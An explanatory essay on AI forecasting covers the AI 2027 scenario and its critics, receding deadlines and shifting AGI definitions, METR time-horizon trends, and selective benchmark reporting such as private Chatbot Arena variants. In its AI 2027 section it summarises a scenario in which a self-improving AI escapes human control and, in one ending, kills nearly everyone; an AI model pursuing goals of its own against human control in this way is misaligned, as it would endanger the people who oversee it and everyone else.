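Some of Anthropic's strongest critics believe its warnings. On 18 November 2026, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited its February decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

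The organisers have audiences too, and releasing the statement on the eve of a record share sale guaranteed attention. But their complaint doesn't depend on Anthropic exaggerating. If Amodei's forecast is too early, Anthropic has alarmed people unnecessarily. If it is right, Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on something its chief executive thinks perhaps nobody should do.

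## How a range of dates became a single year: the case of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published AI 2027 in April 2025 to get readers to take seriously the chance that AI would soon escape human control. It had a link to the industry through Jonas Vollmer, a team member who worked for a fund that had invested early in Anthropic, as Astral Codex Ten mentioned at the launch. But its main reward was attention, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks. They saw a single year first, and only careful readers found the range of dates behind it.

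*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI takes over most of its coding in early 2027, China steals the model, and the AI improves itself until, by December 2027, it is far better than the best people at every mental task. The story then has two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, the United States and China keep racing, and AI with goals of its own kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and people keep control. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look too confident. The team took less care to avoid giving that impression about the year.

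### Why 2027 stayed in the title

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo started the project in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, meaning AI that dominates top experts, was 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. Lifland's median at publication was 2031.

The team considered moving the story a year later. Kokotajlo has since said that a rewrite would have taken a lot of time and hardly changed the implications, and that 2027 was still his most likely year. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and had polished the scenario's prose, gave the same reasons at the launch, including that the year "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the team expected. A footnote on the scenario's front page explained that the story showed roughly the authors' mode and that their medians were somewhat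 later, but it did not give Kokotajlo's median.

The title *AI 2027* came out of a survey of the team. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which had predicted the next few years unusually well. His colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the year. In hindsight he thinks his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to name a year, complained that the team had given up credibility in 2027 to get attention in 2025. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication.

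### How the most likely year drifts from the median

The lognormal is a standard curve for forecasts with a long tail of late dates, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the median wait is *m* years and σ measures the forecaster's uncertainty, the most likely wait is *m* × e^(−σ²) and the average wait is *m* × e^(σ²/2).

If a forecaster's median wait is 5 years from the start of 2025, with σ = 0.8, the most likely wait is about 2.6 years and the average is about 6.9. The table compares this forecaster with one who is more certain and one who is less certain. The numbers are invented, and none of the authors used this curve for their own dates.

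| Uncertainty (σ) | Most likely date | Median date | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Late 2028 | Start of 2030 | Autumn 2030 |
| 0.8 | August 2027 | Start of 2030 | Late 2031 |
| 1.0 | Late 2026 | Start of 2030 | Spring 2033 |

All three forecasters have the same median, but the least certain of them has the earliest mode, so a title based on the mode would make that person's forecast sound the boldest. A little new evidence could also change the title. The forecaster in the middle row considers 2027 the most likely year, with a 14% chance, but gives 2028 a 13% chance. The same forecaster gives a 74% chance that the milestone comes after 2027.

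Medians can also mislead when a story has several stages. Lifland told AXRP that his median was about 2032 for the full automation of coding and about 2035 for AGI, yet he thought the step between them would probably take only about 1.25 years. A long delay at either stage can make AGI late, so the median total time is longer than the sum of the stage medians. For example, two independent stages with lognormal durations, each with a median of 5 years and σ = 0.8, have a median total of about 11 years, not 10. A writer who gives every stage its median length will therefore end the story too early.

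### What detail does to belief

Alexander hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", and Lifland says a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. Psychologists have known for decades that stories can distort judgement. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. They asked some for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second outcome can't be more likely, because it includes the first, but the typical estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first.

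AI 2027 contains hundreds of such details, and each one makes the exact story less likely. Lifland accepts this. For instance, the team made itself choose a specific set of goals for the AI, although he recalls giving that choice only a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The 1982 experiment was about diplomacy and compared two short sentences, so we can only guess how much the details raised readers' belief in the year.

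Lifland also points out that a scenario without surprises can be unlikely overall, even if it describes the most likely event at every step. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the most likely event will describe only calm months, but the chance of at least one extraordinary event over two years is about 52%. He thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, though this would have given critics more to mock.

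### A critic opens the model

The authors published five research supplements with the story, including a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes some of the points and disputes most of the rest.

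The simpler of the model's two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons, here at an 80% success rate. In 45% of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones put together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

including the first. After 45 months the horizon is infinite, even before the model allows for AI speeding up research. titotal objected that the starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum. An AI that could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes.

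The authors replied that a weaker AI should also start with a slower doubling time, which would move the whole curve later. They also defended the infinite horizon, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no longest task it could manage, so its horizon must eventually grow faster than any steady doubling. Both replies are reasonable, but the date still depends on how quickly the doublings shorten, which the data do little to settle. The authors later estimated that each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, not 10%, which moves the point where the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56.

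titotal also ran the model backwards, and found that it implied AI tools had slowed research down in 2022. This was a coding error. The model started with AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and ended with a factor of 8.5 at the superhuman coder. Halfway through, the code gave a factor of 3.06, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing it moved the median date nine months later. The authors paid titotal $500, and paid the same to another critic, Peter Johnson. All the corrections together moved the median of this method, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

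The team had also widely shared a graph that showed AI's time horizons rising steeply towards 2027, but the curve didn't come from the model and contained a separate error. They apologised and noted that the curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical path, so anyone who judged new results against it was testing the scenario more strictly than necessary.

titotal and the authors disagreed most about what such a model is for. titotal thought that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little behind it. The authors answered that the alternative to modelling was "vibes". Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who must assume something about AGI even if they never write down a number. He is right that the choice can't wait for certainty, but a bad model can also give a guess more authority than it deserves. titotal drew six curves through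 similar data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never. The authors liked that part, and said it would have suited their own blog.

### Where the year came from

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the supplements turned the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". That was fair for the forecast of the companies' computing power, which the team made early and put straight into the story. The team also used an early version of another supplement to decide the fictional AI's goals.

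By Kokotajlo's account, the team chose 2027 because it was his median when they started. That median rested on arguments about training AI to carry out long tasks and on a crude early version of the timeline model's second method. The published model came later and helped move his median to 2028, but the scenario kept its original date. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline and takeoff supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning. He has estimated that the timeline model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and almost none of the many people who commented on drafts looked at it.

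Readers who thought the date came from the model therefore had the order backwards. The modelling could still have ruled out 2027, and Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the story if it had. Even the corrected method would not have ruled it out, since a 30% chance is enough to make a year plausible. But that shows only that 2027 was possible, while the title "AI 2027" suggested more.

The critique also started an argument about persuasion. Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance but objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. One commenter thought this was a double standard. The commenter argued that a gripping story persuades equally well whether or not it is true, so anyone who disliked titotal's title should have been at least as wary of a scenario with a professional storyteller and a publicity campaign.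 The scenario's defenders replied that dozens of people had debated its technical claims in drafts before the campaign began.

That review is good evidence that the authors cared about being right, but visitors to the website couldn't see it. A story is a fair way to show what a forecast would mean if it came true but a poor way to show how likely it is, so the probabilities needed to be about as prominent as the year. On 22 November 2025, seven months after the launch, the authors added a plain statement to the front page that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

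### The headlines of January 2026

In December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates. The Guardian reported this as a retreat, writing in its opening line that a leading expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner carried the same article under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories.

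The AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Some compared the old most likely year with the new model's output with every input set to its median, which is neither a mode nor a median of the forecast. Several attributed the dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but the default settings were Lifland's, and his dates were later. A newspaper could therefore report a delay by comparing Kokotajlo's most likely year with a different statistic based on Lifland's views.

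The change is smaller when medians are compared with medians and modes with modes. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, while his most likely year moved from 2027 to about 2028 or 2029, according to Lifland. The Guardian was right that the dates had become later, and the authors admitted that they had not displayed their old medians or new modes prominently. Their website had also shown Lifland's dates first, which they changed after the articles appeared. Editors had reason to prefer a story about an expert postponing the apocalypse to one about a distribution shifting by two and a half years, but the group's own presentation had made that story easy to write.

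### The dates after publication

The authors' medians for AGI show how much the title left out.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

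The two men's forecasts were 11 years apart when they began writing a story with a single date. Both forecasts then moved later, towards 2030 and 2035, before moving earlier again. The move to later dates was small compared with Kokotajlo's earlier changes, since his 2018 answers on Metaculus implied a median of about 2070.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the return to shorter dates in April. New models had kept METR's time horizons growing quickly, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, a judgement he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

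The authors also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research was near. Company incentives can affect an independent forecast this way, because researchers who talk up their progress can lead forecasters with nothing to sell to predict earlier dates. The group said it didn't rely much on such claims, and its other evidence pointed the same way.

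By August 2026, three AI 2027 authors were publishing full ranges for the date when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers. For these ranges, they assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
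| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters in this table from Lifland and colleagues almost agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years on the latest. A single year can't show that pattern, and even their medians show little of it.

### Grading the scenario

The scenario was detailed enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the group put it at 70–90%.

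AI 2027 overestimated some developments and underestimated others. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Measured by time horizons, AI was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the authors' original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve they had shared.

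Lifland and Kokotajlo had a reason to be generous in grading their own predictions, but they headlined a lower figure than they could have. They averaged over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%.

These percentages can be converted to dates. The scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive around March 2028, at 75% around November 2027, and at 90% around June 2027. At 75%, the scenario could still have the right year for one of its main events, but the superintelligence it puts in December 2027 would slip to about late 2028.

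### 2027 after all

On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland's group calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. On this measure the real world was five months ahead of the scenario, although it had been behind on most others. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%.

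The milestone in the update is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Their simple methods gave dates from 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their main model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The authors had rushed the update out, and they called their analysis of why the model had been wrong highly preliminary.

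The headline again gives a single year and leaves out the condition. The authors were also asking companies to pause or slow down. If companies do so, the milestone will probably not arrive in 2027, and a reader who remembers only the headline will count the forecast as a failure.

The year in a title may be a goal rather than a forecast. In July the group published *AI 2040*, which calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who compared the two titles could wrongly conclude that the group had moved its forecast by 13 years.

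A title is also judged differently from a probability. According to Lifland on AXRP, Kokotajlo in early 2026 gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it does, the title will look right, but the 20% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If it doesn't, people will mock the title, but the 20% forecast will score 0.04. Readers who judge Kokotajlo by the title will therefore praise him most if AGI arrives by then, even though his forecast would score worse.

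## How deadlines move and definitions shift

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade AI 2027 because it gave dates and numbers. Many AI forecasts leave out one or the other, and forecasters can also change a forecast's date or meaning after making it.

### Forecasts that can't fail

Nobody can refute a forecast without a date, such as "AI will eventually do every job". The same is true of "language models will never really understand anything", at least until people agree on what understanding is. A forecast dated from the day of speaking is almost as hard to refute if listeners don't write down that day. AI Forecast Ledger lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as expecting AGI in 5–10 years, and Yann LeCun, a critic of today's language models, as putting human-level AI a decade away. Both claims are easy to check if someone records the starting year. But a person who says "in ten years"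 every year makes a new forecast each time, and most of the audience will mistake it for the old one.

Words like "may" and "could" also protect a forecast from being proved wrong. In March 2025 Amodei said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all code, which would have been true whatever happened. A picture caption in Fortune (2025) turned this into a flat prediction that AI would be writing all code by that time the next year, so readers saw a bolder claim than the one Amodei would have to defend.

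### A test for a receding deadline

When a forecaster replaces one date with another, a simple ratio shows how much of the wait has actually passed:

(new date − old date) / (time between the two forecasts)

The ratio is zero if the forecaster keeps the same date, and one if the event always stays the same amount of time away. A negative ratio means that the forecaster now expects the event on an earlier date than before.

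In an April 2024 interview with a large Tesla investor, Elon Musk said he expected AI smarter than any one person "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal, he expected AI to outdo people at anything digital by the end of 2027. His date had moved 24 months in just under 29 months, or about 0.83 months for each month that passed.

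That ratio depends heavily on which statements are compared. In the same interview Musk also said "within two years", according to HeraldLIVE (2024), and counting from April 2026 lowers the ratio to about 0.72. The two milestones also differ, since the second covers law, accounting and research but not physical work, and an AI could plausibly reach one without the other. The choice of starting point matters even more, because Musk's AI forecasts have fluctuated more than they have moved later. Cheddar notes that in 2023 he had said AGI would come by 2029, so over three years his dates have moved earlier and the ratio is negative.

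Musk's forecasts of self-driving cars are better evidence, because he made so many of them about nearly the same thing.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | By |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About the end of 2017 |
| February 2019 | Self-driving with all its features | End of 2019 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of full autonomy | End of 2020 |
| January 2021 | A car that drives more reliably than a person | End of 2021 |
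| January 2022 | A car that drives more safely than a person | End of 2022 |
| July 2023 | Full autonomy, or nearly | End of 2023 |

Between the first forecast and the last, about seven and a half years passed and the predicted date moved back six years, or 0.79 years for every year that passed. Between January 2021 and January 2022, it moved back a full year. For most of this time, Tesla was charging customers in advance for Full Self-Driving, so it had a financial incentive to predict a date in the near future. Tesla began carrying passengers without a driver in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

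### When a later date is honest

Forecasters should change their estimates as evidence arrives, but they shouldn't expect those estimates to rise or fall on average. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and expects next year's evidence to move that figure to either 50% or 20%. The rise to 50% must have a one-in-three chance, because ⅓ × 50 + ⅔ × 20 = 30. If the forecaster thought a rise was likelier than that, their current estimate should already be above 30%. A forecaster whose probabilities for a fixed deadline drift steadily in one direction is therefore ignoring something they could have allowed for. The AI 2027 forecasters moved their medians later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, and their April 2026 update opened by reminding readers that they had promised to update "in both directions" (AI Futures Project).

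Median dates behave differently, because every year without the milestone is evidence that it will come later. The invented forecaster from earlier had a median of 2031, with a 30% chance by the end of 2028, 58% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2040. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that first 30% is ruled out, and half of the remaining probability lies before the middle of 2035. The median has moved four years later in two years, a ratio of 2, even though the forecaster has been honest and has learned nothing else. The 30% chance of an early arrival balances this shift, though nobody asks for a new date in that case.

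A high ratio therefore doesn't show that anyone is being evasive. Repeated misses are stronger evidence. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event an even chance of happening by the end of each year will miss five years in a row about once in 32 attempts. Musk missed all five of his year-end forecasts from 2019 to 2023, and in January 2022 he said he would be "shocked" to miss, which suggests he claimed much better than even odds. His 2024 forecast about AI is a single miss, which could happen to anyone.

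### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known forecast in March 2025, while answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He described a world where AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which put the deadline in September 2025. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure.

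He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but the question was about employment in general. Fortune reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced".

No one measures all the world's code, so the evidence on how much of it AI writes is partial. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on public GitHub contributions. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports a survey of developers at more than 400 companies, and warns that their answers probably reflect how often they hand work to AI more than how much code it produces. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's own figures. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives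 an outside estimate for Anthropic in late 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, based partly on private conversations with employees.

| When | Whose code | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Python functions by US contributors to GitHub | About 30% | Daniotti and colleagues |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic, lines merged | Low single digits | Anthropic |
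| October 2025 | Anthropic, lines merged | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Autumn 2025 | Google, new code | 50% | EconoTimes |
| January–March 2026 | Companies surveyed | 27.4% | DX |
| April 2026 | Google, new code | 75% | EconoTimes |
| April–June 2026 | Companies surveyed | 51.9% | DX |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, lines merged | Over 80% | Anthropic |

Amodei was badly wrong if he meant code in general, since AI wrote only about half of the average company's code nine months after his deadline. If he meant Anthropic's code, he expected the change too soon, because AI wrote about half of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared code when he had expected 90%. But that share had been in the low single digits weeks before he spoke, so a forecast of little change would have been much further off.

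Amodei's own assessment of his forecast has shifted. In September 2025 he put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at "70, 80, 90%". A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but limited the claim to many teams when Benioff pressed him. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that it had happened "at least at some places", and that people had wrongly thought he was predicting the loss of 90% of software engineers. He also called the share of code "a very weak criterion".

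Most of the other scorers judged Amodei's forecast wrong. AI Forecast Ledger, which uses AI models to check its verdicts, marks it "missed". The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which graded it F. Redwood Research also thinks it missed, but found that the share at Anthropic was probably closer to 90% if one counts all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. These scorers agree on most of the facts but disagree about which code to count in the total, which Amodei hadn't specified.

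Anthropic's figures for the share of its code written by AI also varied with what was counted. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of its code (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, an official Anthropic publication gave the figure as "more than 80%". According to a footnote there, the leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experiments, while the lower figure covers only lines merged into production and misses some of Claude's work.

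Amodei is right that the measure is weak. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving a personal opinion, estimated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person implies for total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model predicts that output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the factor falls to around 2. That is an impressive gain, but much smaller than the tenfold rise that "AI writes 90% of our code" suggests.

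Redwood Research worried more about Amodei's failure to admit the miss than about the forecast itself, because Anthropic's safety plans depend on people trusting what it says about its models. It also worried that its own criticism would teach executives to stop making specific predictions. That would be a loss, since critics could show Amodei was wrong only because he gave a number and a deadline six months away. In January 2026 he made another forecast, that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. This is a harder milestone than writing the code, so he wasn't just postponing the old deadline.

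### What happened to "AGI"

Company leaders first used AGI as a target, then disowned the word, and in 2026 some of them announced that it had arrived. The researcher Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for AI that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", according to Briefly's *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword*. OpenAI's 2018 charter replaced the comparison to brains with one based on economically valuable work. Fortune (July 2024) described a five-level scale that OpenAI had shown its staff, running from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Other companies never set a threshold. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, note that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They argue that the vagueness is convenient because companies can raise billions for AGI without being accountable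 for delivering it.

Altman backed away from the term AGI in August 2025. Asked whether the new GPT-5 was bringing AGI closer, he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term", as Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025) reports. Amodei has said he "always thought of it as a marketing term", and prefers to talk about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Later Altman suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. If so, OpenAI passed its goal without ever naming a day on which anyone could have checked whether it had been reached.

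Critics suspect the industry's motives for backing away from the term "AGI". Fortune (2025) cites people, including the physicist Max Tegmark, who think leaders are creating confusion to avoid regulation. Gizmodo (2026) complains that the industry backed away only after investors had committed trillions of dollars to data centres. But there are good reasons to drop the term. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that it now misleads more than it helps, because current systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She says ChatGPT was already "general" in an important sense in 2022, and the field responded by coining the near-identical phrase "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

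The term AGI came back in September 2026, when the release of GPT-6 Astra led Brockman and Huang to say it had arrived. Huxiu notes that Altman had called the term extremely vague shortly before. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Astra's results could support either side. Huxiu lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest level of a mathematics test and 41.4% on a test of office workflows. ARC Prize, which ran the puzzle test on which Astra did best, said it wasn't claiming that the model was AGI.

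Sceptics can also move the threshold, as in Aaronson's "shell game". The only fair way to score an old AGI forecast is by the definition its author gave at the time, but many of the most famous forecasts didn't include one.

### A trend line as a defence

METR's time horizon chart appeals to forecasters who want to avoid these arguments. It plots each new model's time horizon, and for years the points have stayed close to a line of steady doubling. METR doesn't sell AI models, and anyone can extend the line to get a date, so a forecaster accused of choosing a convenient year can point to the chart.

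Companies use it in the same way. Anthropic's June 2026 post on self-improving AI says the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every four months, down from seven. Its examples are three Anthropic models that could handle tasks of four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Those three models imply a doubling roughly every 3.2 months, faster than the trend they illustrate, so the choice of data points can change the apparent trend even when every point is accurate. Anthropic adds that if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 manage tasks that take people weeks. Starting from 12 hours in early 2026, a four-month doubling time gives tasks of about 14 working weeks by the end of 2027, and a seven-month doubling time gives fewer than three.

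METR is more careful than many people who share the chart. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score, and it warns that a five-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can replace five hours of an employee's ordinary day. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, but the plausible range ran from under two hours to more than 20. By 2026 the tests were becoming too easy for the best models. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could manage "at least" 16 hours, and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. The chart is therefore least precise for the newest models, which matter most to anyone extending the line.

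The chart also doesn't show what horizon would count as AGI or as automated coding, so forecasters have to choose one. Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one, which brings the date forward by only about six months if horizons double every four months. The growth rate matters more. Horizons growing steadily from 12 hours would reach a full working year in the summer of 2028 if they double every four months, and in mid-2030 if they double every seven. AI Futures Project says the trend "has its flaws" but considers it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

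A forecast based on a well-supported trend can also be too slow. In early 2025, the time horizon was 90 minutes and the established trend was a doubling every seven months. Extending that trend would have predicted about five hours for early 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

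## How capability claims are selected, staged and corrected

METR's chart shows each model as a single point, and most people likewise learn what a new model can do from a single score. Before a headline reports that score, somebody has chosen a test, a version of the model, the software that runs it, an older model to compare it with and an example to feature. A laboratory can make all of these choices in its own favour without publishing a false number.

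A model's score also depends on which questions are used. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, but 13.3% on the games that are public online. Developers can practise on public questions, so the test's organisers report top scores only on hidden ones, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains for earlier versions of the test.

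### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and learns their names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from swaying votes, but it doesn't stop the company from entering many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few companies do this privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

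Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Each score still contains a random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of two scores will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the true ability, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of 27 about 2. A company could therefore raise its score by about two standard deviations without improving its model.

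Singh and colleagues entered the same model in Chatbot Arena twice without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The site gave each score a margin of about plus or minus 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 22 points above the model's true score.

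In practice, versions differ in their true scores, so some of the gain from picking the best is real. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the error has a standard deviation of σ (here 11 points), the best of 27 will score about 2√(τ² + σ²) above the versions' average, and 2σ²/√(τ² + σ²) of that will be luck.

| Spread of the versions' true scores (τ) | Best score above the average | Real | Luck |
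|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 15 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| 30 | 64 | 56 | 8 |

When versions of a model differ a lot, choosing the best one is mostly ordinary product development. LMArena, which runs the site, defended private testing as a way for companies to learn what people prefer, and disputed some of the figures in Singh and colleagues' paper. But a version can be better on this site without being better elsewhere. When the researchers trained a model on more and more Arena data, its win rate on a test built to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks.

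The size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The first gain would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. In the paper's one real trial of two different versions, the scores differed by 38 points, which fits the smaller standard deviation better. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which they disclose. Cohere's models compete with those of the companies the paper criticises.

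Meta's high Arena ranking for Llama 4 probably owed more to customisation than to luck. The company's announcement quoted a score of 1417, which put it in second place, but that score belonged to an "experimental chat version". TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to please voters.

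### A test that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved over 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%.

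Dataconomy notes that OpenAI's December results had already included a lower bound that matched Epoch's score, and that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used far more computing on each problem. The released o3 was also a different version, tuned for chat and products. Epoch added that the problem set had changed from 180 problems to a later set of 290. Each difference is a reasonable explanation for the gap, but together they mean that customers could not buy the system that scored 25%. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the model came third in a later Epoch ranking, behind two other OpenAI models.

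OpenAI had also paid for the test, FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this came out only when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, asked for it before launching the test in November 2024, and received it just before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back.

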